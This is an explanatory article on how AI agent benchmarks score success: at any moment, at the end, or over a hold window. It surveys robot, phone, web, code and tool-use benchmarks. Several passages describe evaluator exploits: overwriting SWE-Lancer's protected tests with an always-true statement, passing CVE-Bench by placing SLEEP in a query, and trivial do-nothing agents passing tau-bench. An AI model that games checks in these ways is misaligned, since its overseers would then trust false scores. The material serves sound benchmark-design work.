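# Scoring AI agents on reaching a goal once or on the state they leave at the end

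## The two scoring rules, defined on one example

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task by taking one action after another, such as pressing buttons on a phone, running commands on a server or moving a robot arm. Researchers measure how good an agent is by giving it tasks whose result a computer can check and reporting the share it completes. That share depends on when the check takes place, because an agent can reach the goal and then lose it, either by carrying on working or because something it repaired breaks again a minute later. An agent scored by *success once* gets credit for reaching the goal at any moment, while an agent scored by *success at end* gets credit only if the goal holds when the attempt is over.

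The two scoring rules can give different results when a phone agent is told to turn on Bluetooth. Guo, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic-to-Compositional Generalization for Mobile Agents with A New Benchmark and Scheduling System*, tested five existing agents on Android phones and recorded how they failed. One of them was OS-Atlas-7B-Pro, a fairly small model trained to operate screens. On instructions such as "Turn on the bluetooth", it sometimes pressed the toggle repeatedly, turning Bluetooth on, off and on again. Guo and colleagues attributed this to poor progress monitoring, meaning that the agent did not recognise that the task was already complete.

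Suppose Bluetooth is off at the start. The first press turns it on, so under success once the run passes no matter what happens next. Under success at end, the run passes only if the number of presses is odd. Five presses leave Bluetooth on and six leave it off, though an agent that presses five times is no more competent than one that presses six.

*See, Think, Act* (Wu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) measured the underlying mistake one decision at a time. Agents saw screenshots of switches, and in half of the 8,184 test cases the switch was already in the state the instruction specified, so the right response was to declare the task complete. The related model OS-Atlas-7B clicked somewhere on the screen in 64.1% of those cases and clicked the switch itself in 28.7%. After further training taught it to read the switch before deciding, the figures fell to 3.5% and 1.5%.

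### The parts of an episode

An *episode* is one attempt at a task. It lasts until the agent stops, the evaluator stops it or the step budget runs out. The *state* is the condition of the whole environment at one moment, including which app is open, what the database contains and whether Bluetooth is on. The agent usually sees only part of it, such as a screenshot. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment moves to a new state, so an episode produces a sequence of states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, where $s_0$ is the starting state and $s_T$ is the last one.

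The *step budget* $H$ is the largest number of steps the evaluator allows, so $T$ never exceeds $H$. Guo and colleagues set $H$ to about twice the number of steps in a solution by human annotators.

The *stop action* lets the agent end the episode before the budget runs out. The prompt in *Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (2026) gives a phone agent a "status" action, which it uses with the value "complete" when it considers the work finished. The agent may do this immediately if the desired state already holds, for example if the user wants Wi-Fi on and it is already on. A stop action does not change the phone's settings.

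The last definition is the *goal check* $g(s)$, which returns 1 if the task's goal holds in state $s$ and 0 if not. For the Bluetooth task, it reads the phone's setting and ignores the agent's closing message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction with a flight booking. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the "outcome" is whether a reservation exists in the database. Anthropic defines "outcome" as the final state of the environment, so success at end is already the default under that definition.

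### The rules as formulas

Success once is the largest value that the goal check takes anywhere in the episode:

$$S_{\text{once}} = \max_{0 \le t \le T} g(s_t)$$

The agent succeeds if any of the values is 1. In practice, the evaluator runs the check after every step and records the first pass. *OpenRUA* (2026), a work on robot control, uses this procedure, and a recorded success stands even if the state later changes. *SOLE-R1* (2026), also on robots, notes that under this rule a robot that lifts an object only briefly has succeeded.

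Success at end needs one reading of the goal check, in the last state:

$$S_{\text{end}} = g(s_T)$$

The average success-at-end score over many episodes is the share of episodes that finish in a goal state. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) defines its goal success rate this way. The names of both rules follow ManiSkill, a robot simulator that records both "success_once" and "success_at_end".

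A third rule, the *hold rule*, asks for more than one passing moment. The goal check must pass throughout a hold window, and the window can lie in either of two places. It can cover the last $k$ states of the episode:

$$S_{\text{hold}}(k) = \min_{T-k+1 \,\le\, t \,\le\, T} g(s_t)$$

Or it can begin when the agent stops and run for a period $d$ afterwards, while the agent does nothing:

$$S_{\text{after}}(d) = \min_{0 \le u \le d} g(s_{T+u})$$

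Here $s_{T+u}$ is the state at time $u$ after the end of the episode. The minimum is 1 only if every value in the window is 1. *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?* (2026) uses success criteria of this kind for a real robot. A mug that the robot pulls into a marked square must still be there once all motion has stopped, and a mug that it sets upright must stay upright after the gripper lets go.

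The position of the window matters for agents that stop promptly. An agent that presses the toggle and stops at the next step leaves only two passing states, so it would fail a window of the last five states even though it did nothing wrong. For such agents, the evaluator should keep the environment running after the stop. A window inside the episode suits fixed-length simulations, in which the agent keeps acting until time is up.

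Some evaluators also score the stop itself. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Not Sure*, give the example of a household agent that turns on a lamp, fails to recognise that the task is complete and goes on walking through the house. The lamp stays on, so the run passes success at end. Their benchmark VIGIL therefore has two scores. World-state completion, $W$, is the same as $S_{\text{end}}$. Benchmark success, $B$, adds a condition:

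$$B = g(s_T) \times c$$

where $c$ is 1 if the agent ended the episode with a report that matches the true state, and 0 otherwise. If the budget runs out before the agent reports, $B$ is 0 even with the lamp on.

Four imaginary runs of the Bluetooth task show how the two rules differ. In each run that reaches the toggle, the agent takes two steps to get to the right screen and presses the toggle at step 3. The stop action counts as a step that changes nothing.

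| Run | Goal check from step 0 onwards | Success once | Success at end | Hold, last 2 states | End plus correct stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses once, then stops | 0 0 0 1 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Keeps pressing, budget 6 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Keeps pressing, budget 7 | 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Never finds the toggle, budget 6 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | fail | fail | fail | fail |

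A run that passes the hold rule also passes success at end, because both kinds of window include the last state. A run that passes success at end also passes success once, because the last state is part of the episode. Neither implication works in reverse. With $k = 1$, the hold rule is the same as success at end. If the evaluator lets the window lie anywhere in the episode, the hold rule is weaker. It still implies success once but no longer implies success at end, because a robot that holds a spatula steady for two seconds and then drops it would pass.

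Because every pass at the end is also a pass at some point, the difference $S_{\text{once}} - S_{\text{end}}$ can never be negative. It is 1 for a run that met the goal and no longer meets it at the end, and 0 for every other run. Averaged over a set of runs, it gives the rate of *lost success*:

$$\text{lost success} = \overline{S_{\text{once}}} - \overline{S_{\text{end}}}$$

In the table, success once is 75% and success at end is 50%. The difference, lost success, is 25% and comes from the second run. The subtraction is valid only if both scores come from the same episodes and the episodes continue past the first success. If each episode ends as soon as the goal check passes, the first passing state is also the last, so the difference is zero whatever the agent would have done next. ManiSkill's recommended evaluation setup turns off this kind of early ending. Lost success counts runs rather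 than individual losses, so the third run, which lost Bluetooth twice and got it back both times, adds nothing to it.

An agent can also fail on the last state because its action has not yet taken effect. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed tool calls that asked a service to write a value, with delays of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds before the write took effect. Scoring when the interaction ended gave 50 successes out of 200, while waiting for each write to finish gave 200. They added the delays deliberately, so the results do not measure how often this happens in published benchmarks, but they show that "the last state" needs a definition. If an action can still be in progress when the agent stops, the evaluator has to wait for it to finish, or confirm its cancellation, before reading $g(s_T)$.

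PDDL3.0, a formal language from automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions in advance, has covered most of these distinctions since 2006. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (Marzal, Babli and colleagues, 2017) describes its operators. "Sometime" corresponds to success once. "At end" corresponds to success at end, and a goal with no operator counts as an "at end" goal. "Hold-during" requires a condition to hold throughout a stated interval. If the plan finishes before that interval begins, the condition need only hold in the final state, on the assumption that nothing changes after the plan ends. That assumption is reasonable for a plan on paper but much less so for a live server. "Within" sets a deadline for reaching a condition but doesn't require the condition to last. Marzal and colleagues note that the standard syntax cannot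 require a condition to come true by a deadline and persist from then on, because that would mean nesting one operator inside another.

### What the step budget does to each score

A larger step budget can only raise success once. Every additional step is another opportunity for the goal check to pass, and no later event can take a pass away. This has an awkward consequence for agents that act without any aim. Suppose that at each of 50 steps such an agent meets the goal with probability 0.05, independently of the other steps. The probability that it misses every time is $0.95^{50}$, or about 0.077. Its score is therefore

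$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92.3\%$$

on success once, and 5% on success at end. With a budget of 10 steps its success once would be 40.1%, and with 100 steps 99.4%, while success at end would stay at 5% throughout. A hold window of the last two states would bring it down to 0.25%.

Anthropic's guide describes pass@k, the chance of at least one success in $k$ separate attempts at a task, and pass^k, the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. Those measures count across attempts, whereas success once and the hold rule count across the steps of a single attempt. For the aimless agent, the formulas are the same. One 50-step episode under success once gives it the same chance of success as 50 separate attempts under pass@50, even though the episode is reported as one attempt.

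Independence between steps is an artificial assumption, and it flatters success at end. A setting on a phone normally stays as it is until something changes it. Suppose instead that the aimless agent has a 5% chance per step of meeting the goal while it is unmet, and some other chance per step of undoing it while it is met. Success once after 50 steps is 92.3% in every version of this model, since only the first arrival counts. Success at end varies with the chance of undoing:

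| Chance per step of undoing the goal | Success once | Success at end |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (the independent case) | 92.3% | 5.0% |
| 5% | 92.3% | 49.7% |
| 0% | 92.3% | 92.3% |

So success at end screens out lucky runs only when the agent could easily undo the goal after reaching it. If nothing the agent does can undo the goal, an agent that wanders until it reaches the goal by chance gets full credit under either rule.

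If an agent stops by itself, extra budget after that point doesn't affect its success at end. If it never stops, the budget determines when the evaluator checks the state, as with budgets of 6 and 7 in the Bluetooth runs. Running out of budget can be common. In tests by Guo and colleagues on 50 tasks in local phone apps, OS-Atlas-7B-Pro ran out on 72% of the tasks and succeeded on 2%. The 72% may include runs that reached the goal and went past it as well as runs that never came near it. Telling them apart would require checking for the goal at every step.

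A hold window inside the episode also uses part of the budget, because the agent must reach the goal at least $k - 1$ steps before the end, whereas a window after the stop uses none of it.

Long budgets are hardest on agents that can do permanent damage. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) analyses a severe kind of loss, in which an action takes the environment from a state where the goal is still within reach to one where it no longer is. Deleting the only copy of a file that the task needs would be such an action, and switching Bluetooth off would not. Let $\pi_t$ be the probability of such an action at step $t$, given that none has occurred before. The probability of getting through $H$ steps without one is

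$$\prod_{t=1}^{H} (1 - \pi_t)$$

The chance of avoiding the loss stays above some fixed positive level, however long the run, only if every $\pi_t$ is below 1 and the sum of all the $\pi_t$ is finite. A constant risk of 1% per step fails this condition, since the chance of having avoided the loss falls to 36.6% after 100 steps and 0.7% after 500. The risk per step has to shrink quickly as the run goes on, and the simplest way for an agent to do that is to finish and stop.

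Casheekar and Tangirala point out that whether a budget belongs to the task is a separate question. If the claim is that an agent succeeds within 30 actions, the limit is part of the definition of success. If the evaluator stops watching after 30 actions to save money, the limit carries no information about what the agent's unfinished work will do later.

### Goals that are states, events or preservation

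The formulas treat every goal as a property of a state, which fits some goals better than others. "The service is running" and "Bluetooth is on" are *state goals*, which can become true, stop being true and become true again. The choice between success once and success at end matters most for these goals.

"The agent sent the message" is an *event goal*. Once the agent has sent the message, nothing that happens later can change the fact that it did. A goal check that reads states can detect an event only through a trace it leaves. If the trace is permanent, success once and success at end agree. This is true in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026), whose simulated service has no operation that restores an earlier database state. Its evaluator compares the final database with the one produced by replaying a correct solution. This comparison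 would also catch a mistaken second refund, which a check that only looked for a refund would miss.

Traces can also mislead, as two tasks in *Benchmarking Mobile Device Control Agents across Diverse Configurations* (2024) show. To verify a phone call, the evaluator looks for an active end-call button and the right number on the screen. Both disappear when the call ends, so an agent that placed the call correctly and then hung up would pass under success once and fail under success at end. To verify "turn on wifi", the evaluator looks for a system log line recording that the phone's settings app enabled Wi-Fi. The goal is a state, but the line records an event and remains in the log if the agent switches Wi-Fi off again. Searching the whole log at the end of the episode therefore amounts to success once. An agent that finds Wi-Fi already on and correctly leaves it on produces no such line.

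*Preservation goals* require that something stay as it was, such as that nothing else on the phone has changed or that the other files are intact. These goals already hold in the starting state, so every run passes them at step 0 under success once, even if it later wipes the phone. The same flaw affects any other state goal that holds at the start, such as the switches in the benchmark of Wu and colleagues. An agent that turned one of those switches off would still pass, because the switch was on at the start.

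The strict rule for preservation asks for the condition in every state of the episode:

$$S_{\text{always}} = \min_{0 \le t \le T} g(s_t)$$

Success at end is more lenient and accepts an unwanted change if the agent corrects it before finishing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) uses this rule for an online shopping cart, which must end up with only the requested items, in the right quantities. An agent that adds a wrong item and later removes it gets the same score as one that never added it. This is harmless for a cart, but it would be a poor rule for a medical device that must not lose power or a file that must never become public, because the harm there happens before the agent finishes.

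Most real instructions combine the types. "Turn on Bluetooth", for example, tacitly includes "and leave everything else alone". Planning has a standard form for such combinations. *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning* (Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues, 2025) defines a plan as valid if the goal holds in the last state and the whole sequence of states satisfies every constraint. One of the constraints it defines, "at most once", allows a condition to be true during at most one unbroken stretch. If a run had to meet both this constraint and success at end, the seven-step Bluetooth run would fail because the setting went on, off, on, off and on, and the run with a single press would pass.

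Under success once, all parts of a combined goal must hold at the same step, because the formula takes the maximum of the complete check. Recording the best value of each part separately and combining them afterwards is a looser rule. Suppose the instruction is to turn on Bluetooth and set an alarm. An agent that turns Bluetooth on, turns it off again and then sets the alarm would pass under the looser rule, although the phone was never in the state the user wanted.

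## What existing benchmarks check, and when

Robot benchmarks tend to give credit if the robot reaches the goal at any moment, while benchmarks for software agents tend to score only the state the agent leaves at the end. Researchers who use a benchmark's tasks usually adopt its scoring rule too, so scores in 2026 can still depend on a rule written in 2020 or 2024.

### Robot manipulation

ManiSkill records two scores for every episode: whether the agent reached the goal at any point, and whether the goal was still met at the end. According to its guide to learning from demonstrations, in which a robot imitates recorded examples, success once is generally the only metric that matters and the one that research typically reports. The *Setup* page for reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trial and error from rewards, lists both metrics without recommending either. Researchers using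 either setup could therefore also report how often an agent reaches the goal and then loses it.

Meta-World, a set of 50 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, checks only whether the agent reaches the goal at least once. The environment returns a success flag after every step. According to Metaworld's *Evaluation* page, an episode succeeds if the flag is 1 at any point, "not just at the end of the episode". The sample code also stops the episode at the first success, so the results can't show whether that success would have lasted.

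The benchmark dates from 2020 and researchers still use it widely. Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, rebuilt its tasks in a faster simulator and kept the rule. In their version the robot succeeds if

$$\lVert x - x^{*} \rVert < \epsilon$$

holds at least once, where $x$ is the position of the object, $x^{*}$ is the target position and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. They call this "less restrictive" than requiring success at the end. The condition contains nothing about speed, so an object that slides through the target area on its way off the table would pass.

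Two papers can both score success once and still measure different things. Metaworld's sample code allows 500 steps per episode, while Joshi and colleagues allow 150, and under success once extra steps can raise the score but never lower it. Joshi and colleagues also changed the robot and adjusted the training rewards, so the step limit is not the only difference. They mention a practice in earlier work of running several evaluations and reporting the highest success rate, which takes a maximum over evaluations as well as over steps. They report an average instead.

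BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated benchmark of household activities, reads the state at the end. BEHAVIOR-1K's *Evaluation and Rules* for its 2025 challenge define the goal of each task as a list of conditions and rank entries by

$$Q = \frac{\text{goal conditions that hold at the end}}{\text{all goal conditions}}$$

averaged over 50 tasks. A robot that puts two of three cups on a shelf scores 2/3. One that puts up all three and then knocks two of them down scores 1/3. The evaluator cuts a run off after twice the average time that people took in the demonstrations. Simulated time, distance driven and hand movement only break ties, so needless activity that leaves the goal intact costs very little.

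Even in BEHAVIOR, part of the score can come from the first success. Its simulator checks after every step whether to end the episode, and a task can count success as a reason to end it. In such a task, a robot gets its full score as soon as all the conditions hold and cannot then spoil the result. Partial scores still depend on the state when time runs out.

### Code and the command line

SWE-bench gives an agent a report of a real bug in an open-source project and asks for a patch, a set of edits to the code. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes the scoring in its audit of ten agent benchmarks. The evaluator applies the patch and runs unit tests, small programs that check whether particular functions behave correctly. It checks only the submitted patch, so an agent that wrote a correct fix halfway through and then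 replaced it with a wrong one gets no credit for the earlier version.

A SWE-bench result is only as reliable as the tests behind it. One task concerns a plotting library that mishandled missing values in two columns of data, x and y. An agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then had different lengths, which would happen whenever only one column had a missing value. The patch was wrong, but it passed because the test removed values from both columns in the same rows. During 2024 and 2025, leading developers often quoted SWE-bench scores when they released models.

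Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of work, including compiling programs, training models and configuring systems. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) calls it the standard benchmark for command-line agents. Each of its 89 tasks has an instruction, a container (an isolated software environment), a test suite and a reference solution. The tests run after the agent has finished and can examine the whole container, whereas SWE-bench evaluates only a patch. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) ran version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench with a five-hour limit per attempt and averaged results over three attempts per task.

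A test that runs at the end, in an environment the agent has controlled, is reliable only if the agent cannot change the test. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive that the agent could access. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. An agent could score 100% without doing any of the jobs by replacing the tests with a statement that is always true.

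### Phones, desktops and websites

OSWorld has 369 desktop computer tasks and scores each with its own script, which inspects items such as files, application settings and web pages. The scripts can award partial scores. *PACT* (2026), a paper on training agents to operate screens, limits agents to 100 steps and counts a task as a success only if it receives the full score of 1.0. Its best model completed 163 of the 369 tasks. Counting partial scores on the same runs could produce a higher figure.

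OSWorld's scripts check only the part of the state that the task concerns, so, as Zhu and colleagues point out, an agent could do harm elsewhere on the computer without losing credit. They also found that some scripts look for particular elements on live websites, and that 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke when the sites changed. This lowered the measured success of a leading open-source agent on the Chrome tasks by 28 percentage points.

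*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) has 116 tasks in 20 phone apps, and most of its checks read the phone's files, databases and settings. If the task is to send a text message, for example, the check looks in the messaging database for the right words and phone number. For a few tasks, such as setting a timer, it reads the screen instead. Rawles and colleagues call these rewards "durable", meaning that the checks are less likely to break when an app changes its appearance. They do not require the result itself to last.

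Tasks with two parts allow partial credit. The score for "Turn on WiFi and open an app" is the average of two checks, so an agent that does only one gets 0.5. Both checks apply to the same moment, so an agent gets no credit for turning on Wi-Fi if it turns it off again before then.

In the *AndroidWorld* (2024) documentation, Google Research tells developers to set a "done" property when the agent has finished. If the agent never does so, the run ends after about twice as many steps as a person needs. Google Research does not specify there whether such a run passes if the agent reached the goal. The score therefore depends on how the evaluation treats an agent that turns on Wi-Fi and then keeps navigating the settings until its steps run out, and anyone comparing published results needs to know how each evaluation treated such runs.

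Agents have now largely solved AndroidWorld. The best agent at its release completed 30.6% of the tasks, and *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) reports 100%. However, in 35 of the 341 successful runs of that paper's final system, the agent took more actions than AndroidWorld allows, so enforcing the limit would have cut those runs short. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare smaller models and training methods. *MAPLE* (2026), one such study, warns that the benchmark's fixed checks sometimes fail an agent that completed the task by a valid route the designers had not foreseen.

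WebArena asks agents to find information on simulated websites or change something on them. Its evaluator compares an answer with a reference, either by matching text or by asking a language model to judge. It checks a change by reading a particular part of a page or database and, like OSWorld, ignores changes elsewhere. The language model can also misjudge answers. It accepted 45 minutes plus 8 minutes as the length of a journey when the right answer was 63 minutes. Newer work has adopted WebArena's design. *WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of more tedious web tasks, follows its implementation.

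Many web benchmarks now run inside a common framework called BrowserGym. One of them is WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in business software. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) explains that the framework calls a function named validate after every action. The function returns a reward and a flag that can end the episode. *WorkArena* (2024) describes the same arrangement. The framework doesn't require an episode to end at the first success, because whoever writes a task decides when to raise the flag.

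That decision can change the scoring rule without changing the goal check. Suppose the task is to put one laptop in a shopping basket. If validate raises the flag as soon as the basket contains one laptop, the episode ends before an agent prone to clicking twice can add a second, and the agent passes. If validate waits for the agent to send a closing message, the same agent can add the second laptop and fail.

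BrowserGym's sample task asks for the year of Einstein's birth and ends on the agent's first reply, right or wrong. Any reply containing "1879" passes, even if it lists other years too. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) builds on BrowserGym but checks the final state of the website's backend, however the run ended. An agent that finishes the task and then uses up its 40 actions without stopping still gets full credit. This measures success at end without requiring the agent to stop, whereas navigation benchmarks and VIGIL include stopping in the score.

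### Tool use in conversation

τ-bench puts an agent in the role of a customer service worker for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written policy and uses tools that read and change a database. When the conversation is over, the evaluator compares the whole database with the correct one and, for some tasks, also looks for required text in the agent's replies. A booking that the customer did not ask for therefore causes a failure, even if the agent also made the right one. Of the three benchmarks in the audit that compare states, τ-bench was the only one that Zhu and colleagues credited with checking the irrelevant parts as well as the relevant ones.

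Comparing final states does not reveal the order of events, or whether the agent did something forbidden and then reversed it. *ToolSandbox* (2024) addresses this with *milestones*, events that must happen during a conversation, and *minefields*, events that must not. Milestones can have a required order. In a messaging task, the agent must look up the contact before it sends the message, but it can complete some other preparatory steps in any order. The evaluator scores a run by how closely it matches the milestones, and gives it zero if it matches a minefield.

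Each milestone is an event goal, so reaching it at any point counts, as in success once. If undoing a step should count as a failure, the task's author has to specify that, for instance by adding a minefield. Turning the score into a success rate also requires a cut-off. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026), which still uses ToolSandbox, counts a run as successful if it scores above 0.55, so a run can pass without fully matching the milestones.

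### The rules side by side

| Benchmark | What the evaluator reads | When it reads | What ends the episode | Do unrequested changes count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill | The simulator's success condition | Every step; reports both any step and the last | Step limit | Only through a task's failure condition, if it has one |
| Meta-World | Success flag | Every step; the first pass counts | First success or step limit | No |
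| BEHAVIOR-1K | List of goal conditions | End of episode | Time limit or a condition set for the task | No |
| SWE-bench | Submitted patch, through unit tests | After submission | Agent submits, or a limit | Only if they make a test fail |
| Terminal-Bench | The container, through a test suite | After the agent finishes | Agent stops, or time limit | Only if they make a test fail |
| OSWorld | Files, applications and web pages | After the agent finishes | Agent stops, or step limit | No |
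| AndroidWorld | System state, sometimes the screen | After the agent finishes | "Done" property or step budget | Depends on the task |
| WebArena | Answer, and part of a page or database | After the agent finishes | Agent stops, or step limit | No |
| BrowserGym and WorkArena | Whatever the task's validate function reads | After every action | The task's flag, or a limit | Depends on the task |
| τ-bench | Whole database, sometimes required text | End of conversation | End of conversation | Yes |
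| ToolSandbox | Events during the conversation | Across the whole run | End of conversation, or a limit | Only if they match a minefield |

None of these rules requires the goal to stay met after the agent stops. This hardly matters for a saved file or a patch, because nothing else is likely to change it. It matters more for Terminal-Bench tasks that involve configuring a system, because a service can pass the tests and crash an hour later.

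### Why the rules differ

Stopping an episode as soon as the agent succeeds saves computation. A full evaluation on Meta-World's 50 tasks takes 2,500 episodes, one for each of 50 goal positions per task, with up to 500 steps per episode and 1.25 million in all. If a robot typically succeeds by step 100, stopping there saves four fifths of the steps in a typical successful run. Software evaluations save time by checking less often. Reading a success flag in a simulator takes almost no time, but running a project's test suite after every command could take longer than the agent's own work.

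Another reason to count brief or partial success is that it can show which methods are making progress on tasks where nearly every run fails. Rawles and colleagues give this reason for the partial rewards on AndroidWorld's two-part tasks, which they say help with gradual improvement. That was a good reason when the best agent completed 30.6% of the tasks, but it is weak now that an agent has completed all of them, because good agents are more likely to differ in whether they finish cleanly.

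Software benchmarks also began checking final states to replace an older method, which compared each action with a recording of a person doing the task. Rawles and colleagues argue that this comparison is misleading because an agent can take a different route or correct a mistake along the way. A check of the final state accepts different routes, including those that cause damage the check doesn't cover.

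Researchers keep old scoring rules so that they can compare new results with earlier ones. If every earlier paper reports success once, a new paper that reports only success at end will look worse merely because its rule is stricter. But a shared scoring rule does not by itself make results comparable. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that Meta-World's maintainers had replaced its training rewards without documenting the change, and that later papers compared results across the two versions. On a set of ten tasks, published figures put MOORE ahead of an older method, Soft-Modularization, by 88.7% to 71.8%. When McLean and colleagues trained both methods on the same rewards, Soft-Modularization was ahead, by 84.9% to 83.2% on the new rewards and by 71.4% to 61.4% on the old ones.

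Comparability with earlier work is a reason to keep reporting success once, but it doesn't justify reporting that measure alone. With ManiSkill's setup, a paper can report it and also show how often the robot reached the goal state but was no longer in it at the end.

### When the right outcome is no change

Some τ-bench customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that did nothing, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o had completed 35% of the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which replied with the entire contents of the database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because a few more tasks require only that certain text appear in the reply.

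Repeating the tasks does not expose the problem. The agent that does nothing gets the same result every time, so its pass^k is 38% for every $k$. The pass^k of a more capable agent that sometimes makes mistakes would fall as $k$ grows, making that agent look worse by comparison.

Checking at a different time doesn't help either. When the agent should refuse, the goal is to preserve the starting state, so an agent that does nothing passes under success once, success at end and any hold window. Success at end at least fails an agent that wrongly changes the ticket, but under all of these rules, an agent that read the policy and refused scores the same as one that never read the request.

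This makes the overall score hard to interpret. An agent that passes 50% of the airline tasks could be bad at changing bookings, or it could be good at changing them but never refuse. If it passed every task that a do-nothing agent passes, it completed only 12 of every 62 other tasks, or about 19%. If it passed none of the tasks that a do-nothing agent passes, it completed 50 of every 62 others, or about 81%.

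WebArena has the same weakness as τ-bench. An agent that did nothing passed 4.4% of the benchmark's tasks. The language model that judges replies in WebArena accepts an empty reply to some questions that have no answer.

Zhu and colleagues propose a remedy in their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they based on 17 benchmarks and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist has 43 items, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary by co-author ddkang. Under the checklist, developers of benchmarks that compare states should accept every state a successful agent could produce, check both relevant and irrelevant parts of the state, and choose goals complex enough that a trivial change is unlikely to satisfy them.

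Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack vulnerable websites, exposed a flaw in its evaluator. One attack makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is correct, so the attacker can learn the contents from the delays. To check whether this attack had worked, the evaluator looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log, which showed only that the command had arrived. An agent could pass by putting the word anywhere in a query, even if the database never executed the command. This inflated measured performance by 32.5%.

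A more complex goal state doesn't help when the agent should refuse a request, because the correct final state is the starting state. Another item is useful for these tasks. It asks developers to report the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing, alongside the scores of real agents. Running a trivial agent takes almost no effort. Of the ten benchmarks in the audit, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, had published anything similar, which was a set of results from a search engine. Given the do-nothing score, a reader can see that 35% on the airline tasks is lower than what an agent gets by doing nothing.

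An evaluator can also require evidence of the refusal, for example by checking that the agent's reply gives the rule that forbids the change. BrowserGym offers an action for declaring a task impossible and giving a reason. If the evaluator ignores the reason, an agent that declares every task impossible will pass every refusal task, so developers should include an agent that always refuses among the trivial agents they test. Reporting refusal tasks separately from tasks that require a change would also remove the ambiguity in the 50% example, whichever trivial agent the developers choose.

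## Deciding who ends the episode, and scoring the decision to stop

An evaluator can end an episode as soon as the goal check passes, let every episode run for a fixed number of steps, or wait for the agent to stop by itself. Only the third option makes the score depend on whether the agent recognised that it had finished.

If the evaluator ends the run at the first success, success once and success at end become identical, and neither shows whether the agent can detect that it has finished. Suppose two household robots have to turn on a lamp. One would stop once the lamp was lit, and the other would press the switch again and turn it off. Both pass if the evaluator ends each run when the lamp comes on, because neither robot has to decide when to stop.

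A fixed-length run continues after the first success, so evaluators can see when an agent reaches the goal and then loses it. This suits a robot arm that can hold a block in place until time is up, but it works badly for an agent that moves with every action. In *Structure over Reasoning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disabled the stop action of a navigation agent and let it walk for 40 steps. It came within three metres of its destination in 77.42% of episodes but was still within that distance at the end in only 20.97%. With its stopping procedure switched on, it succeeded in 42.11% of episodes and took about half as many steps.

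In most benchmarks for robots and simulated household agents, the evaluator ends the episode rather than the agent. Of ten earlier benchmarks that Chen and colleagues compared, six work this way and four give the agent a stop action. None of the ten separately scores whether the agent correctly judged that its task was complete.

### Success and oracle success in navigation

Navigation research has the longest experience with this problem. In the benchmark R2R-CE (Room-to-Room in Continuous Environments), an agent receives written directions through a simulated building that it has never seen. It moves forward 0.25 metres at a time, turns in steps of 15 degrees and has to issue a stop action at the destination. The episode is a *success* if the agent stops within three metres of the goal, and an *oracle success* if it came within three metres at any point on its path. If $d_t$ is the distance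 to the goal at step $t$, then

$$\text{success} = 1 \text{ if the agent stops and } d_T \le 3 \text{ m}$$

$$\text{oracle success} = 1 \text{ if } \min_{0 \le t \le T} d_t \le 3 \text{ m}$$

Oracle success is a version of success once that checks the agent's distance from the goal. The name refers to an imaginary oracle that tells the agent to stop when it is closest.

In *AlphaNav*, Karim, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) tested what a real oracle of this kind would do for a small navigation model. One trained version had 53.6% success and 62.2% oracle success. When they replaced only its stop decision with a perfect one, which ended the run within 1.5 metres of the goal, success rose to 72.5%.

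That is about ten points higher than oracle success. It can be higher because oracle success covers only the path the agent walked, which ends wherever the agent stopped. An agent that stops in the hallway gets no credit for the bedroom it would have reached ten steps later. Perfect stopping corrects these premature stops as well as the missed ones. So in at least 10.3% of episodes, the agent stopped before it came near the goal and would have reached it by continuing.

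Premature stops were the more common mistake. Over three training runs, the model stopped without having come within three metres in 34.0% of episodes, while it passed within three metres and still failed in 8.9%. The model stops when its estimated probability of having arrived exceeds a threshold. Karim and colleagues found that any threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 gave a success rate between 51.6% and 53.3%, so the cause was not simply too much or too little caution. In one failed run the agent passed close to the goal, but its estimate peaked at 0.82, below the threshold of 0.9. A lower threshold would have caught that case but also let the agent stop in more wrong places.

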